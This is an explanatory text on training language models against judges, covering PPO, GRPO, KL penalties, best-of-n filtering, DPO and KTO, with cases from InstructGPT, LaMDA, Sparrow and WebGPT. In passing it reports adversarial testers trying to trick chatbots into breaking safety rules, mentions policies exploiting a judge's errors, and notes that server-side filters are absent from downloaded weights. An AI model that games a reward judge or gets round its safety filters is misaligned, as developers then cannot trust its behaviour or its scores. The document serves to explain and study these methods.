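### One score for every token

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update splits into one piece per token:

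$$(r - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The update multiplies every token's gradient by the same advantage. Suppose a 200-token maths solution goes wrong at token 150 and gets a reward of 0 against a baseline of 0.5, so its advantage is -0.5. The update lowers the probability of all 200 tokens, including the 149 before the mistake, because the judge gave the finished answer a single score that doesn't show where the mistake was.

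Training can still work because it averages over many samples. The correct opening steps also appear in successful solutions, where the update raises their probability, and these increases roughly cancel the decreases from failed solutions. The faulty step appears mostly in failures, so its probability falls. This takes so many samples that Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled texts to train each policy, even for continuations only 24 tokens long.

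### InstructGPT's objective

Maximising the judge's score does nothing by itself to preserve the model's other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added two more terms when they trained InstructGPT, and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

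The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's answers, and the second is over passages $z$ of pretraining text. $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen supervised model used as the reference. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the added terms.

The reward $r$ is the only term that distinguishes a helpful answer from a useless one. The KL penalty is lowest when the policy is identical to the supervised model, which is where training starts. Without the reward, the objective would give the policy no incentive to change its answers, and training would only improve its predictions of pretraining text.

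The second term is the KL penalty. Suppose the supervised model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the policy has raised this to one in a thousand. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.69, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 0.51. The penalty is negative for an answer that has become less probable, but its average over the policy's answers is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which can't be negative. In practice, the algorithm applies the penalty token by token and adds the score at the end of the answer.

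Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty in 2019 and gave several reasons for it. It keeps the policy's answers varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style experiments it was also part of the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Maximising a score for positive sentiment without the penalty, they say, leads to incoherent text. (A later section covers how policies exploit a judge's errors.)

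Choosing $\beta$ was difficult because runs with the same value could end up at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target distance instead. After each batch, the program adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2%, raising it if the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it if the policy was too close.

The last term, the pretraining mix, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. When Ouyang and colleagues trained models without it, those models did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the likely end of a passage (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Adding the mix narrowed these gaps and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Labellers liked the answers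 about equally well with or without the mix.

Increasing the KL penalty never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, and it cut the reward substantially. Using GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the supervised model made little difference. The penalty probably failed to restore the scores fully because it compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, which contain little French translation or reading comprehension, while the pretraining mix covers all sorts of text.

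### PPO limits each update

Generating answers is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the answers. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, corrects for this with the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it:

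$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

It then maximises, on average over the tokens,

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

$A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1 - \varepsilon$ to $1 + \varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.5. If its advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability until it passes 0.6. Beyond that point the gradient of the expression is zero, so this token contributes nothing more until the next batch. If the advantage is negative, the algorithm lowers the probability until it falls below 0.4. The clip never blocks a correction, so if updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token with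 a positive advantage to 0.3, the algorithm still raises it.

On the first step for a batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect. It starts to matter on later steps. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch. A training run can have thousands of batches, so these small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead measures the policy's total distance from the reference model, which stays fixed.

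PPO also gets its baseline from a network. This *value function*, typically about as large as a language model, reads the answer up to each token and predicts the final reward. In Lambert's example, an answer earns a reward of 0.73. The prediction rises from 0.45 at the first token shown to 0.73 at the last, so the advantage shrinks from 0.28 to zero. Tokens therefore get different advantages even though the judge gave only one score. These differences come from the value network's predictions and are only as accurate as those predictions.

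For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues started the value function from a copy of the reward model.

### GRPO compares answers to the same prompt

A value network takes a lot of memory and is hard to train well. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for maths, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt instead. The group's average reward is the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$ is

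$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The rest is much like PPO, with the same clip, except that the standard version subtracts the KL penalty from the objective directly and not from the reward.

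With a yes-or-no judge, each reward is 1 or 0. For a group of eight answers, the formula gives:

| Answers judged correct | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none in the group |

When all eight answers get the same verdict, whether yes or no, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The verdicts on that prompt then don't change the model's parameters, though a KL penalty still can if the objective includes one.

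Groups of answers are often unanimous when the policy solves a problem nearly always or almost never. In a group of eight, the chance that all the answers are right or all are wrong is under 1% if the policy solves the problem half the time, but 66% if it solves it 95% or 5% of the time. As the policy improves, more of its training prompts stop contributing to the parameter update. Larger groups help, and with 64 answers the chance at a 95% solve rate falls to about 4%.

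Sampling a problem the policy always solves only wastes computation, since the exact gradient would be zero too. Problems it never solves are a bigger loss, because training on them might improve the policy the most, but the judge's score can't have any effect until the policy happens to produce a correct answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to nearly unanimous groups. In the table, the lone correct answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65, though its reward is only 0.875 above average. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, but Lambert points out that the extra weight can be useful on hard problems that the policy has solved just once. With a learned reward model, the division can also magnify trivial differences. If the two answers in a group of two score 1.20 and 1.21, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the judge had called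 one wrong and the other right.

Another problem is that the standard version averages over the tokens of each answer, so it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. With an advantage of −1, each token gets a hundredth of the total push in a 100-token answer but only a thousandth in a 1,000-token answer. Some newer methods instead weight all tokens in a batch equally.

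Clipping can also stop learning too early. If a reasoning step starts with a probability of 0.01, the policy learns nothing more from it in that batch once its probability reaches 0.012. *CISPO* addresses this by limiting the size of the ratio while still letting every token contribute. *GSPO* computes one ratio for the whole answer, to match the single reward. Lambert says both came from organisations training very large models in which only part of the network runs for each token, because token-by-token ratios are unstable in such models.

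### What laboratories say they use

PPO was the standard method when ChatGPT appeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) calls GRPO the dominant algorithm for training models to reason. DeepSeek used GRPO for both V3 and R1.

Lambert describes how DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model from 2025. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its base model on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, then ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until the scores levelled off. It collected about 800,000 good answers, mostly from the resulting model, and used them for another round of supervised training. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. DeepSeek used reward models mainly in this last round. Alibaba trained its larger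 Qwen 3 models in a similar way.

Ai2's Tülu 3 used much less reinforcement learning. Ai2 trained it on about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, then ran reinforcement learning on only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers.

KL penalties have become less common, and many developers of reasoning models turn them off. This makes some sense when a program checks the answer, because there is no learned reward model whose scores become unreliable on unfamiliar text.

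The newest recipes often end with *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which several developers use to combine their specialist models into one. The student model writes an answer, and a specialist's probabilities then give the student a target at every token, so this step doesn't rely on a single score for the whole answer. The specialists still go through extensive reinforcement learning. Xiaomi was the first to document the method, for MiMo-V2-Flash. Nvidia ran it twice in a row for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and GLM-5's developers used it after three stages of reinforcement learning.

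These models are all open or have detailed technical reports. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude haven't published full details of their current training, so the public doesn't know which of these algorithms they use.

### How much of the network moves

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or related methods such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters were unchanged. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from a base model with no supervised stage, the figure was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only about 6 to 15% unchanged.

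The changed parameters were spread through almost all the layers. The researchers also repeated two training runs but froze all but these parameters. The new models scored slightly higher on tests than the models from the original runs, and more than 90% of their parameters ended up with the same values.

The judge's score affects more of the network than it appears to, because rounding hides many of the changes. Developers usually store and run models in *bfloat16*, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky used GRPO to train five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and examined individual training steps. At each step, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% looked unchanged in bfloat16 afterwards.

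A parameter has to move by roughly 1/256 of its own size before its bfloat16 value changes. For a parameter of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step in these experiments moves a parameter by about the learning rate, 0.000003, so about 26 steps in the same direction would have to add up before the bfloat16 value changed. Training programs usually keep a second copy of the parameters in 32-bit floating point, a more precise format in which the small steps accumulate.

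*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies while training a model with 30 billion parameters. A single update changed more than 99% of the parameters in the precise copy but fewer than 1% in the bfloat16 copy. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) warns that if a program keeps no precise copy, steps too small to change the bfloat16 copy are lost.

Counts of changed parameters in finished models also depend on how large a difference counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Adjacent bfloat16 values near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart, so this test can miss real changes to small parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance that scales with the size of the parameter. It reports that 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after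 supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a small model after a long and varied training run.

Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation. They compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting checkpoint, with different data and algorithms. The visible changes overlapped more than chance would predict. In one layer, the overlap score was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 for random placement. They argue that the starting model's structure steers the changes towards certain regions, and that rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

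How far each parameter moves may be more informative than how many move. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the main layers of a 14-billion-parameter model by about 0.1%. No parameter moved by more than 1% of the typical spread of the original parameters. *PRISM* (2026) found that *mid-training*, an extra round of training on selected text before reinforcement learning, changed the parameters 370 to 580 times as much as reinforcement learning did.

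Researchers have not settled why reinforcement learning changes parameters less than supervised training does. Mukherjee and colleagues mainly attribute the difference to the data, because the policy trains on its own answers, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. When they used supervised training on a model's own filtered answers, 91% of the parameters stayed unchanged. The KL penalty made almost no difference, with 69.8% of parameters unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

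Miahi and Belilovsky instead emphasise the learning rate, which has to be low because reinforcement learning becomes unstable otherwise. They used a rate of 0.000003, while Lambert lists rates about 3 to 27 times higher (0.00001 to 0.00008) for the supervised stage of Ai2's OLMo models. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the apparently unchanged parameters did change when they raised the learning rate. Both explanations could be right, but comparing public checkpoints can't separate them, because the supervised and reinforcement learning stages usually differ in both data and learning rate.

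## Does it matter whether a judge filters answers or trains the model?

LaMDA, a chatbot that Google described in 2022, used the same judges to pick which of several draft replies a user would see and to pick the conversations for its further training.

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) started from a pretrained language model with 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, held 6,400 conversations with a version of it. Other crowdworkers then marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether each reply made sense, was specific to the conversation and was interesting. Five people labelled each reply, and it counted as having one of these qualities if at least three answered "yes".

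Sensibleness alone is a poor target because dull replies nearly always make sense. GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", scored 70% on it. "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't counted as specific because it would suit thousands of other remarks.

The researchers collected safety labels from another 8,000 conversations. They told crowdworkers to chat naturally, to raise sensitive topics or to try to make the model break its safety rules. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three labellers said the reply didn't break it.

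### One network that writes and rates

LaMDA used one network both to write replies and to rate them, with no separate reward model. The researchers turned the labels into text by adding the name of a quality after each reply, such as SENSIBLE or UNSAFE, and then a 1 or a 0. In these examples the loss covered only the final digit, so the network learned to predict ratings the same way it predicts words. It learned to write replies from other examples, where the loss covered only the reply.

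To judge a draft, the system added the name of the quality after it and read the probability of the target digit. This took little extra compute because the network had already processed the conversation and the draft, and needed only a few more tokens.

When a user wrote something, LaMDA generated several candidate replies. The system dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

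$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose one candidate gets 0.9 for sensible, 0.3 for specific and 0.1 for interesting. The sensible score counts three times, so the total is 3.1. Another candidate gets 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 3.5, so the user sees this one even though it is slightly less likely to make sense. A candidate that failed the safety check would never appear, even with a total of 4.

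The researchers also ran the judges over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data and kept the 800,000 that scored well on safety and quality. They then used ordinary supervised training, with no policy gradient, to teach LaMDA to write the replies in those turns. The judges affected the writer's parameters only by selecting its training examples.

Crowdworkers rated the results on separate test conversations. The figures are the percentage of replies with each quality, and "grounded" is the share of replies making factual claims whose claims a reliable source supports:

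| Version (137 billion parameters) | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| With quality and safety judges | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
| With judges and search training (LaMDA) | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

The judges cut the share of unsafe replies from 12% to 5.4% on a test set that crowdworkers had written to provoke such replies. Model size affected safety much less. With the complete LaMDA recipe, 93.8% of a 2-billion-parameter model's replies were safe, compared with 88% for the pretrained 137-billion-parameter model.

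The pretrained model also wrote 16 candidates for each reply, and the system chose one by probability and length. The gains therefore didn't come just from having more drafts. But the version with judges combined filtering, ranking and training on the selected dialogue, so the table can't show how much each contributed.

The gap was largest when the chatbots played a role. Thoppilan and colleagues gave LaMDA and the pretrained model the same opening line, in which the chatbot introduces itself as Mount Everest. Crowdworkers found 65% of LaMDA's messages helpful, compared with 18% of the pretrained model's. When a user asked how tall it was, the pretrained model replied that it would not give its "vitals" and that the user was probably unworthy of the information. LaMDA replied that it was over 29,000 feet. As a music recommender, LaMDA was helpful 57% of the time and the pretrained model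 31%.

In these comparisons, LaMDA had also been trained to use a search engine, a calculator and a translator. Crowdworkers looked up the chatbots' claims and marked messages with unsupported information as unhelpful, so access to search probably accounts for part of the gap. The researchers didn't test these roles with a version that had judges but no search. Even with search, about 30% of LaMDA's Everest replies contained facts that the crowdworkers couldn't trace to a known source.

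### Sparrow and WebGPT

DeepMind trained its research chatbot Sparrow by reinforcement learning, with rewards from two judges, a preference model and a rule model. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), participants compared several answers to the same question, and their choices trained the preference model. Other participants tried to trick the chatbot into breaking rules such as "don't make threatening statements". Those conversations trained the rule model, which estimates whether a reply breaks a rule.

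The team also used the two judges to rerank Sparrow's candidate answers during conversations. Reranking and reinforcement learning each improved the original model on its own, but the combination worked best. Participants who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules succeeded 8% of the time. The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often.

OpenAI found reinforcement learning less useful in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-only browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained the model to imitate people answering questions with the same browser, then trained a reward model on human preferences. OpenAI says the team optimised against this judge with either reinforcement learning or *rejection sampling*, which here means best-of-n.

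The best version used best-of-n on top of the imitation stage, with no reinforcement learning. Synced (2021), a technology news site, identifies it as the 175-billion-parameter model with one answer chosen from 64. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. The lead over the demonstrators is modest, but the model had learned to browse by copying them. Using the judge to select answers raised the model above the demonstrators without changing the writer's parameters.

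### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

Filtering and training both change the probability that a user sees each possible answer, so their results can be compared even though the operations look very different. The comparison requires the policy that training would produce if the algorithm worked perfectly.

Take one prompt. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

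where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides everything by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

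To check this, take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get the score:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this for $r$ in the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the KL divergence depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

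$\beta$ determines how much a difference in score changes the odds of one answer relative to another. At $\beta = 1$, scoring one point higher multiplies an answer's relative odds by 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

### Three answers, three methods

Suppose the reference model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It writes the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%, and the judge scores them 0, 1 and −2.

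A filter might block the third answer whenever it comes up and have the model try again. The other two answers keep their ratio of two to one, so users see them 67% and 33% of the time.

For the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.6 \times e^0 = 0.600$, $0.3 \times e^1 = 0.815$ and $0.1 \times e^{-2} = 0.014$. They add up to 1.429, and dividing each by this total gives 42%, 57% and 1%.

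With best-of-4, the user sees the second answer if it is among the four samples. The chance that it isn't is $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so the user sees it 76% of the time. The user sees the third answer only if the model writes it four times in a row, which happens once in 10,000 tries.

| Method | Answer 1 (score 0) | Answer 2 (score 1) | Answer 3 (score −2) | Average score | KL divergence from reference |
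|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dropping answer 3 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Ideal policy, β = 1 | 42% | 57% | 1% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Best-of-4 | 24% | 76% | 0.01% | 0.76 | 0.49 |

Best-of-4 gets the highest average score but moves further from the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, subtracting the divergence from the score leaves 0.27 for best-of-4 and 0.36 for the ideal policy. With a weaker penalty, the ideal policy would move further too. At $\beta = 0.54$, its probabilities are 24%, 76% and 0.1%, almost the same as those of best-of-4.

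The filter also fits the formula. If every permitted answer scores 0 and every forbidden one scores minus infinity, the exponential is 1 for the permitted answers and 0 for the forbidden ones, and the ideal policy becomes 67%, 33% and 0%. Perfect training against such a judge would therefore produce exactly the same probabilities as the filter.

Conversely, a system can produce the 42/57/1 distribution without training, by accepting each answer with a fixed probability. It always accepts the second answer, accepts the first 37% of the time and the third 5% of the time, and draws again after each rejection. These acceptance rates are $e^{r-1}$, the ideal policy's multiplier rescaled so that the best answer is always accepted. The system needs an average of 1.9 draws per accepted answer.

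Unlike the other methods, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Raising the second answer's score from 1 to 10 would therefore leave its share at 76%, while its share under the ideal policy would rise above 99.9%. This protects best-of-n from a judge that exaggerates differences, but it also means that a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

### How far best-of-n can move a model

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the model that writes the answers is at most

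$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking all the model's possible answers from worst to best. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's output that scores below a given answer, so that 0.9 means the answer beats 90% of what the model writes. If no two answers tie, a single sample is equally likely to have any value of $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples has probability density $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. Best-of-n therefore makes an answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

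$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound is 0.64 for best-of-4 and 3.17 for best-of-64. The true value in the three-answer example was 0.49, which is lower because the same answer can come up more than once in the four samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and gives cases where the true divergence levels off as $n$ grows. In the three-answer example it can't exceed $\log(1/0.3) = 1.20$, because best-of-n can at most show the second answer every time.

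When a judge filters answers, the KL divergence from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so large changes require many samples. A KL divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 samples for every prompt. A trained policy can move that far while generating only one answer per prompt.

### DPO trains the policy without a separate judge

RLHF starts from a judge's scores and looks for the best policy. Direct preference optimisation, which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, uses the rearranged formula above, which expresses the scores in terms of the ideal policy and the reference model.

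In the three-answer example, dividing each answer's ideal probability by its original probability and taking the logarithm gives −0.36, 0.64 and −2.36. These are the scores 0, 1 and −2, each lowered by 0.36, which is $\log Z$. A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the shift doesn't change its predictions.

For real prompts nobody can compute $Z$, because it sums over every possible answer. It is the same for all answers to one prompt, however, and disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the policy's version of the scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

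$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute, so the algorithm can minimise it by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of pairs, without sampling any answers.

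Suppose a person prefers the second answer in the example to the first, and $\beta = 1$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios are 1, the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the probability of the second answer from 30% to 36% and lowers that of the first from 60% to 50%, the difference becomes 0.36 and the loss falls to 0.53.

With enough pairs covering all the answers, perfectly trained DPO and RLHF policies are the same, but they can differ if the pairs leave gaps. Suppose the data compares only the first two answers, and training lowers the probability of both to 15%. The second answer's probability has halved while the first's has fallen to a quarter of its old value, so the loss drops to 0.41. But the policy now gives the third and worst answer 70% of the time. Nothing in this data penalises that answer, whereas a reward model might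 generalise from other prompts and give it a low reward in an RLHF run.

### KTO learns from single verdicts

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but a user who presses thumbs-down has judged only one. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), from 2024, works with ratings of single answers. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

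KTO uses the same log-ratio as DPO to measure how much more probable an answer has become:

$$s = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference point $z$ is an estimate of the policy's average drift, measured as its KL divergence from the reference model. Leaving out optional weights for the two kinds of label, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma(\beta(s - z)) & \text{if the label is yes} \\ 1 - \sigma(\beta(z - s)) & \text{if the label is no} \end{cases}$$

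Training therefore pushes approved answers above the reference point and rejected ones below it. With $\beta = 1$ and $z = 0$, every answer starts with a loss of 0.5. When an answer's probability doubles, its loss falls to 0.33 if it was approved and rises to 0.67 if it was rejected.

The optional weights help when one label is much more common than the other, as when users complain far more often than they praise. Because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends, an example that strongly contradicts the policy has little effect on training. This helps if the label is a mistake but hurts if the policy is wrong. KTO computes a score from the policy the same way DPO does, but it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, so DPO's argument for reaching the same ideal policy doesn't apply.

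### Fine-tuning on the answers a judge selects

Developers can also use a filter to produce training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, typically 4 to 64, and a reward model selects the best one. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the policy on the selected answers, and the developer repeats the process with the new policy. In policy-gradient terms, each selected answer gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so training never directly lowers the probability of an answer.

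Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 this way in 2023. The early rounds used only fine-tuning on selected answers, and later rounds followed it with PPO. Meta sampled the answers from its largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the same selections. One intermediate version, trained only on data from the round before, got worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta added the best answers from earlier rounds. Filtering answers at the time of use wouldn't have caused this forgetting, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

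LaMDA's training on 800,000 turns worked on the same principle, but its judges selected from existing conversations and not from the model's own answers.

If the policy imitated its selected answers perfectly, one round with four samples would turn the 60/30/10 distribution into 24/76/0, and the user would get the effect of best-of-4 from a single sample. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of this imitation can make a policy at most as good as best-of-n from the old one. A second round of best-of-4 would raise the second answer's share from 76% to 99.7%, the same share as best-of-16 from the original model. The procedure has no term like a KL penalty, so after enough rounds the policy would give the same answer every time.

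*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls the method almost as effective as PPO and "completely stable". Each supervised step is stable, which is an advantage, but Llama 2's trouble with rhymes suggests that "completely" is too strong.

Training can also prepare a policy for a filter that will stay in place. The energy-based account describes methods that compute the loss on the answer that best-of-n returns, instead of on a typical sample. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the effect on reinforcement learning. Each answer's weight includes the factor $n u^{n-1}$ from the KL calculation. With 64 samples, this factor is 34 for an answer that beats 99% of the others, but only 0.08 for one that beats 90%. Training therefore concentrates on the best attempts, and failures matter little if one attempt in the group succeeds.

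The resulting model may give worse answers on average but a better best answer across many samples. This is a sensible trade if the product always draws 64 samples. If the developer later removes the filter to save money, users will get the average answer from a model whose training put little weight on the average.

### What perfect training leaves out

The formula for the ideal policy assumes that training can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. In a real network, all the prompts share the same parameters, the gradient is noisy, and the run ends before the objective reaches its maximum. Best-of-n reaches its distribution exactly, because it leaves the reference model unchanged and only chooses among that model's answers.

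Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted a reward model's performance in best-of-n much better than they predicted how well it would train a policy. This may be because a best-of-n judge ranks a few answers from a fixed model, while during training the answers keep changing and the judge has to score kinds of text that may be unlike any it was trained on.

A bad judge can do harm even if it only filters answers. If it overrates a kind of bad answer that the model seldom gives, the best of 64 samples will often be that kind of answer. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, warn that larger values of $n$ can amplify errors in the scores, and propose choosing $n$ by a cautious estimate of the improvement over the original model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*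 (2026) distinguishes two things that best-of-n depends on: how close the judge's scores are to the true ones, and how good the reference model is.

A filter judges the answer to each new prompt, so only the judge has to generalise. With training, the judge has to score the training answers well, and then the policy has to apply what it learned to prompts that neither has seen. When this works, one set of examples improves behaviour on a wide range of requests. It can also fail unnoticed, because no judge checks the answers during use. Filters work poorly on prompts where nearly every draft fails. If each of 16 drafts independently has a 90% chance of failing, all of them will fail about 19% of the time, and the product has to show an error or a stock refusal.

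A filter adds computation to every request, so over time it can use more than the one-time training of a model. Best-of-4 writes three extra answers per request. After about 670,000 requests, it would have generated as many extra texts as the two million that Ziegler and colleagues sampled to train each policy, though this comparison ignores the computation needed for gradients. A large chatbot service would reach that point quickly. A system can write the candidates in parallel to save time, but it can't show the user the winning answer word by word as the model writes it, because the judge can't choose a winner until the candidates are complete.

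LaMDA's shared network meant that judging answers took little compute, but the system still had to write the extra candidates. Methods that sample more exactly from an ideal distribution can be even slower. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) measured the time per answer for several methods applied while a model is in use. It found that methods based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revise a draft at random and keep or reject the changes, were poorly suited to efficient use.

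A filter is easier to reverse than training. A developer who finds that a filter blocks too many medical questions can make it less strict the same afternoon. If training caused the problem, the developer has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which also undoes the run's other improvements, or train again and check that nothing else has got worse. But because a filter is separate from the model's parameters, it is also easier for others to remove. Anyone who downloads the parameters gets the effects of training, but not a filter that runs on the developer's servers.

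Suppose the reference model writes the best answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge scores it one point above all the others. Best-of-64 would return it for 0.6% of requests. The ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would return it for 69% of requests, and best-of-n would need almost 12,000 samples per request to match that.

Best-of-n starts from the same one in 10,000 odds for every user. Training starts from those odds too, but each success makes the answer more likely to turn up again, and progress on easier prompts may also raise its probability.

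If the model never writes a suitable answer, neither method helps, and someone has to show it one. LaMDA learned to use search this way. For the safety and quality labels, crowdworkers had only rated what the model wrote, but for search they wrote the queries themselves and corrected its replies. The model learned to imitate them from 40,000 turns of dialogue.

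## What checks a chatbot's answers while it is in use?

LaMDA's filter compared finished drafts before the user saw any of them. Chatbots now usually show an answer while the model is still generating it, so any check has to keep up with the text. Most of these checks are classifiers, which run alongside the tuned model on the developer's servers.

### One message from start to finish

If a user asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how manufacturers make a live vaccine, classifiers check the message first. Anthropic says in its help pages that these classifiers run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its 2026 models. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says that several classifiers can run at once, each checking for a different type of harm.

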